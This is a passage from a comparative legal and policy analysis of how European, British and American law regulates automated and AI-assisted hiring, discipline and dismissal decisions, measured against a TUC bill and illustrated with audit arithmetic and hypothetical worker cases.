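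The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the French regulator. The drivers did not have to prove they were employees or pay for a lawsuit. But the deactivations took place between 2018 and 2022, and the fine did not come until August 2026. The money does not go to the drivers, who have to claim any compensation separately.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Its draft lists the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving a right not to be subject to them. An employer could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would remove one of the main arguments against automated shortlisting. The European Parliament and the Council would both have to agree to the change. The proposal is separate from the AI omnibus that delayed the AI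 Act's high-risk duties.

### Britain's replacement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For most solely automated decisions, an employer no longer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions and can rely on its legitimate interests instead. Strict conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data.

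In exchange, the safeguards apply to every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. Under Article 22C, the employer must give the person information about the decision and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A also defines "solely", which the old law did not define. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Under Article 22D, ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

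Supporters of the change can fairly say that the old exceptions were confusing and that a person wrongly rejected by software needs a remedy more than a prohibition. The new law is better than the bill on one point, because Article 22C requires an employer to tell an applicant that software ranked her and the bill does not. The requirement applies only if no human was meaningfully involved.

The bill would nevertheless change British law more now than when Allen and Masters drafted it. In 2024 it would have added duties to an existing restriction on automated decisions. Since February, employers have been able to automate most dismissals or rejections without first showing that they need to. The bill would restore a precondition by banning high-risk decision-making before a WAIRA. The new articles also have no equivalent of the bill's 28-day limits, and workers must enforce the articles through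 the Information Commissioner's Office or an ordinary court, because the employment tribunal cannot hear the claim. Neither the old article nor the new ones cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) already combines data protection with employment rights, but only for people who work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. It applies to systems that "take or support" significant decisions, which is almost the same trigger as the bill's. Because those systems don't have to use AI, the directive covers a wider range of technology than the bill, but it covers far fewer employers.

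The directive also prohibits some uses of data outright. A platform's automated systems may not:

- process data about a person's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
- infer characteristics such as ethnicity, migration status, disability, health or union membership;
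- identify a person by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

These prohibitions apply from the start of recruitment. The rule on emotions goes further than those in the bill and the AI Act, which apply only when biometric data is used. A platform would break this rule if it inferred a courier's mood from her messages to customer support.

Platforms must tell people which systems they use, what kinds of decision the systems make or support, and which data and main parameters matter most. Workers' representatives receive a fuller account. Platforms must have enough trained staff to oversee the systems, with authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that is equally harmful.

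*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives some evidence for that rule. Nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas had ever lost access to their accounts because of an algorithm, and almost half of these turned out to have done nothing wrong. That is a high error rate for a decision that immediately stops someone's income, although the figures are self-reported and come from only one US state.

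| | TUC's bill | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Ending someone's work | Software may decide, but a human must reconsider on request | A human must decide |
| Reasons | Normally within 28 days of a written request | In writing, no later than the day the decision takes effect |
| Review | Normally within 28 days of a request | Written reply within two weeks of a request |
| Regular assessment | WAIRA at least every 12 months | Evaluation at least every two years, involving workers' representatives |
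| Collective consultation | At least a month ahead, then every 12 months | Before introducing a system or substantially changing how it is used |

A courier therefore gets answers sooner than under the bill, but the bill requires assessments twice as often. The directive also handles software updates better, because it requires a new consultation whenever the software changes substantially. Workers' representatives can choose an expert to help them, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The bill instead lets unions request the data itself, which helps only if they have someone who can analyse it.

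Many platform workers are officially self-employed. The directive presumes that they are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the European Commission estimates that about one in five platform workers is wrongly classified. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also cover the genuinely self-employed, whom the TUC's bill leaves out. But the genuinely self-employed have fewer collective rights under the directive, because platforms have to consult only the representatives of workers in an employment relationship. The right to reasons and review also excludes people who count as "business users" under an EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaints procedure.

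### The missed deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Writing the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

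The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take states that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour law while implementing the directive.

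Even under a national law, a platform in Germany might avoid obligations by using subcontractors to employ its couriers. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, wants food delivery platforms to employ couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) agree in *Employees without Employers* that a ban on subcontracting would help. The directive requires states to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those who contract directly with a platform, but a courier first has to establish which company is responsible for what.

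### Extending the rules to everyone

The European Commission planned to propose a Quality Jobs Act by the end of 2026, with a chapter on algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces. Its consultation of unions and employers closed on 28 September. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several instruments. The responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped for adoption in early December. The Commission does not appear to have published a proposal by 5 December, so there is no text to compare with the TUC's bill.

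In December 2025 the European Parliament called for a law under which humans would always take decisions on hiring, dismissal, discipline and pay. Such a law would be stricter than the TUC's bill. Aloisi and De Stefano want risk assessments before and during use, independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy. The bill's audit defence, by contrast, can release an employer from liability for a discriminatory tool that it bought and checked.

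The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) demands binding legislation, and its *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* calls for a "human-in-control" principle. Finnish unions want workers to have a say before employers introduce new technology, according to Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026). Aloisi and De Stefano argue that even this is too little, because hearing about a system shortly before its installation gives workers no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover the system's design. By that standard, the bill's month of notice is short, although the employer must use it to seek agreement with the union.

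BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, opposes new legislation, arguing that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing consultation law already cover the subject. Employers can also point out that a delivery platform runs on one central system, while an ordinary firm may have separate programs for rotas, payroll, door passes and sales targets, each with its own updates. If only 4% of European firms use software to sanction workers, the worst abuses may be uncommon.

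The 4% figure is inconclusive because sanctions are only one use of algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey for the Commission in which 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies already used AI or algorithmic management. They also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to generalise from, but the result counts against the assumption that consultation must slow everything down. The employers' claim that existing law is enough is weakest on human review, because Article 22 provides for such review only when decisions are solely automated, and the AI Act gives workers a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision reconsidered.

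### The test cases

In the EU, the rejected applicant has a reasonable claim under Article 22. A recruiter's glance is unlikely to count as meaningful oversight, and SCHUFA supports the applicant's claim if the employer nearly always follows the ranking. The employer's best defence is the contract exception. Under the 2018 guidelines, a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, but a firm with eighty applicants could hardly make that argument. Even if the exception applies, the applicant can contest the result and ask for a human to review her application. Article 22 does not protect her if the recruiter read her CV and formed an independent view.

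In Britain, the employer would need an exception only if the tool used sensitive data. If the glance did not count as meaningful involvement, the employer would have to tell her about the decision and offer human intervention. British courts may consider SCHUFA but do not have to follow it.

The warehouse employee's three warnings were solely automated, and a disciplinary warning that can lead to dismissal probably has a significant effect. If a manager then dismissed her merely because she had three warnings, the dismissal may count as solely automated too. An EU employer would struggle to show that unreviewed warnings were necessary for her contract. She could complain to the regulator and claim compensation, but whether she got her job back would depend on national employment law.

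A British employer could defend the warnings as lawful if it had informed her and given her a real chance to contest them before a human. Ordinary unfair dismissal law would not help her in December 2026, because she has only six months' service and most claims require two years. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts that period to six months from 1 January 2027, so her dismissal date could matter more than data protection law.

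Suppose instead that she is a courier, and a delivery app closes her account after three automated warnings. In Italy, a human would have to make that decision, and she would be entitled to written reasons by the day it took effect. If she asked for a review, she would get an answer within two weeks, whether or not she was an employee, unless she counted as a business user. The directive does not say how carefully the human must consider the decision, so a platform might still have someone approve it with a quick click. That would be harder to defend because the directive requires the person to have training and the power to override automated decisions.

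A courier in Germany or France whose account was closed could not yet rely on the Platform Work Directive against a private company, and would have to use Article 22 of the GDPR, as the French Uber drivers did. In Britain she would have the Article 22C safeguards whatever her employment status, but the TUC's bill would protect her only if she was a worker. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that Deliveroo riders who were free to send a substitute were not in an employment relationship for the purposes of trade union rights. A courier on similar terms might have no right under the bill to challenge the closure of her account.

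## New York City's hiring-tool law and US state laws

American employers can mostly use any software to hire and dismiss people, provided the results do not discriminate. Some cities and states also require employers to audit a tool or tell people about it. They rarely require employers to assess a tool before using it, whereas the TUC's bill would require this through a Workplace AI Risk Assessment (WAIRA).

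Supporters of this approach can point out that discrimination law already covers software. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits an apparently neutral selection method if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot show that it is job-related and necessary. The Supreme Court accepted this theory, called disparate impact, in a 1971 case about aptitude tests and diploma requirements. A claimant does not have to prove intent or understand the algorithm, because a large enough gap in selection rates can start the case. Lawyers often work for a share of the damages and can sue on behalf of thousands of people at once. Published audits give these lawyers evidence and help employers avoid vendors whose tools perform badly.

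Recruiters have biases too, and nobody publishes their selection rates, so a law that delays the adoption of software could leave applicants worse off. But lawsuits protect applicants only if they know that software rejected them and somebody has measured the difference in selection rates between groups. This has mattered more since April 2025, when an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, leaving those cases largely to private claimants and the states.

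### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers automated employment decision tools, but only when they are used for hiring or promotion, not for pay, discipline or dismissal. According to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, the law defines such a tool as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

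The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrowed the definition in its rules. A tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

If an employer gives an AI ranking 30% of the weight, and interviews and experience 35% each, New York City's law does not apply, even though a poor ranking could easily keep someone from getting the job. The TUC's bill would apply as long as the ranking supported the decision.

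An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

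The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of use could cost up to $546,500, none of which goes to the applicants.

### The audit arithmetic

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) tells the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity, and to divide it by the rate of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool selects 40 of the women and 60 of the men:

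- women's selection rate: 40 / 200 = 20%
- men's selection rate: 60 / 200 = 30%
- women's impact ratio: 20% / 30% = 0.67

The auditor repeats the calculation for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool in the example fails that test and would have needed to select 48 women to pass. But the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, because it ignores sample size. If the tool treated both sexes equally, a gap as large as the one in the example would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Selecting 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men gives the same ratio of 0.67, but with so few applicants that gap could easily arise by chance.

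DCWP says its calculations are consistent with the federal guidelines, but the city law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool unless someone successfully challenges it under discrimination law.

A good ratio can also be misleading. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example appears to merge data from different jobs, and even different employers. Merging can hide discrimination completely, as in this invented example:

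| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 45 of 150 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) | 1.00 |

Women are less likely than men to get either job they apply for, but the combined figures show perfect equality because more women applied for the job that was easier to get.

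The audit does not have to cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors may therefore report the same ratios even if one examined the tool much more closely than the other.

### Who complies

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024) by Wright and colleagues, in which 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. Only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit, and only 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to candidates.

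The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters gave the output too little weight for the law to apply. Employers do not have to publish or register that decision, so an outsider cannot distinguish a firm that uses no AI from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to stop using the tool or conclude that the law did not cover them.

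The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective" in the December 2025 audit, citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

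The audit made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency committed to adopting most of them. Better complaint handling will help only applicants who know about the tool. To find the other violations, the agency would have to ask employers what software they use and how much weight they give it, though the narrow definition would still remain.

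### Audit as a duty or a defence

New York City's law requires an audit whether or not anybody complains. Under the TUC's bill, an employer accused of discrimination through AI would have to disprove the claim, or show that it had audited a bought-in tool and supervised its use.

In practice, the TUC's bill would give employers more incentive to audit than New York's law does, although New York's law gives the more direct reason on paper. An employer in New York that audits has to pay for the audit and publish results that could be evidence against it, while one that decides the law does not apply runs little risk of a fine. Under the bill, a thorough audit could save an employer from having to compensate a claimant, and the employer would not have to publish it. A tribunal would also consider the quality of the audit, whereas New York's rules mainly require certain calculations.

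The bill therefore gives a large employer that buys its tools more reason to audit them, but only if it expects claims. Few rejected applicants will sue if they never learn about the software. An employer that built its own tool cannot use the defence, so the defence gives it no incentive to audit. New York's duty covers both kinds of employer, and the published audit results can help applicants who could not afford to investigate a tool themselves.

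### Illinois, Colorado and California

Illinois relies mainly on discrimination law. HB 3773, signed in August 2024 and effective from 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act. Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions from recruitment to discharge, or use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. They must also give notice that they use AI in these decisions. The law does not require an audit, an explanation or human review.

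Colorado's original 2024 law, SB 24-205, went much further. It would have required many employers to assess the impact of their AI systems at least once a year, which made it the nearest American equivalent to the WAIRA. It never took full effect. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

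Colorado's new duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). They apply when software "materially influences" a decision about matters such as employment. Ranking or scoring people counts if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision. The employer must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against the person, the employer must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days, even if the person doesn't ask. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider.

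Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines human review more strictly than most laws. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". But employers only have to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may prove as troublesome as "reasonably practicable" in the TUC's bill. The law also excludes routine scheduling, so it would probably not cover the supermarket shift planner that Allen and Masters count as high-risk.

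Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January and held a hearing on a draft on 26 October, according to the office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The draft would require employers to give specific principal reasons for a rejection. Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that, under this requirement, employers could not use a tool whose vendor cannot supply those reasons.

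California regulates through several agencies. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions. They make the quality of an employer's anti-bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant to a claim or defence. This resembles the bill's audit defence, but testing does not guarantee that the employer will win. Separate privacy regulations apply from 1 January 2027 to larger firms and those that trade heavily in personal data. These firms must give notice and, with some exceptions, let workers and applicants opt out of significant decisions made without human involvement.

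In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have covered hiring as well as dismissal. HR Dive reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which applied even to businesses using "the most innocuous tools". The bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored SB 947, declared victory.

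GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which applies from 1 July 2027 and covers only discipline and dismissal. An employer may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If it relies primarily on software, a human must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the employee so when it announces the decision. Once someone shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the software. But the human can corroborate a warning with the same data that produced it, so a reviewer might only confirm that the sensor log matches the alert. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

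| | Decisions covered | What people learn | Human review | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Hiring and promotion | Advance notice and published audit results | None | City agency |
| Illinois | Hiring to dismissal | That the employer uses AI | None | State agency and the person affected |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Hiring, pay and dismissal | Advance notice, then an explanation within 30 days | On request, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
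| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Notice with the decision, and their own data on request | Required if the employer relied primarily on software | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| TUC's bill | Hiring to dismissal | An explanation on request | On request | The person affected |

Colorado's law comes closest to the TUC's bill overall, because it covers both hiring and dismissal and gives people an explanation and a review even if a human was involved. California's SB 947 is closer on the burden of proof, and stricter on dismissal because it requires a human check without anyone having to request it. Neither law requires an employer to assess a tool in advance or consult a union. Until 2030, Colorado's law also gives employers 60 days to correct a violation, where possible, before the attorney general can sue, and it creates no new right for individuals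 to sue.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the campaign group EPIC has contested each federal move since then.

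Two drafts in Congress would have more force if enacted. One, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). That wording might leave rules on how employers use AI in place, though companies could argue that a duty on vendors to document their tools concerns development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Smith expects the differences between states to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

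The effect on workers of a federal override of state AI laws would depend largely on whether it spared general discrimination law. Title VII is a federal law, so the override would not affect it. The duties in Colorado and New York City to tell people about the software would be more at risk.

### Suing the vendor

The main test of existing American law is *Mobley v. Workday*. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and aged 40 or older, applied for over a hundred jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself, arguing that it was the employers' agent.

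In July 2024, the federal court in Northern California let the case proceed. The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. It did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that Workday recruited people for employers. The court later conditionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together.

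In June 2026 the court allowed further claims against Workday to continue, including one that its software used signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability. ASE, an employers' association, interprets the ruling to mean that vendors based in California can be sued under that state's law over rejections anywhere in the country, but thinks an appeal court might overturn it. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated.

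Mobley's theory that vendors can themselves be liable as employers' agents could fill a gap in the TUC's bill. The bill covers decisions that an employer's agent makes, but if the employer has the audit defence, the applicant has no clear way to sue the vendor instead. Under Mobley's theory, the applicant could sue the company that knows most about the tool, and one case could cover rejections by many employers. But the theory may not apply to a vendor that only supplies software and leaves the screening to its customer.

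A vendor with bargaining power might require employers by contract to reimburse it for any damages. But Holland & Knight (2026) points out that Colorado's new law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions.

### The test cases in America

New York City's Local Law 144 applies if the recruiter considered little besides the ranking. The employer should then have notified the rejected applicant and published an audit. But if the employer decided that the recruiter gave more weight to experience, it will have published nothing, and the applicant may never learn about the tool.

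Even if the law applies, she cannot demand an explanation or a review of the decision. A published impact ratio of 0.67 for women would help her bring a discrimination claim, but the employer could defend the tool as job-related. Under the TUC's bill, the employer would have to disprove discrimination even if she had no such figures.

Colorado's new law would not help her if the employer rejected her in December 2026. If it rejected her after 1 January 2027, it would have to describe the ranking's role within 30 days and, if commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider her application. Looking at the ranking again would not count as a review. If the employer refused, she could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the new law.

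New York City's law does not help the dismissed warehouse worker. From January, she could get an explanation and ask for a review in Colorado. From July, the three unreviewed warnings would probably break SB 947 in California, since each looks like a disciplinary decision made solely by software. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the possible remedies.

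However, most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a good reason. A Californian manager could therefore check the warnings, disagree with them, and still dismiss her for another lawful reason or none. UK employers already have to justify most dismissals of established staff, and the TUC's bill would also protect staff against unfair reliance on AI from their first day at work.
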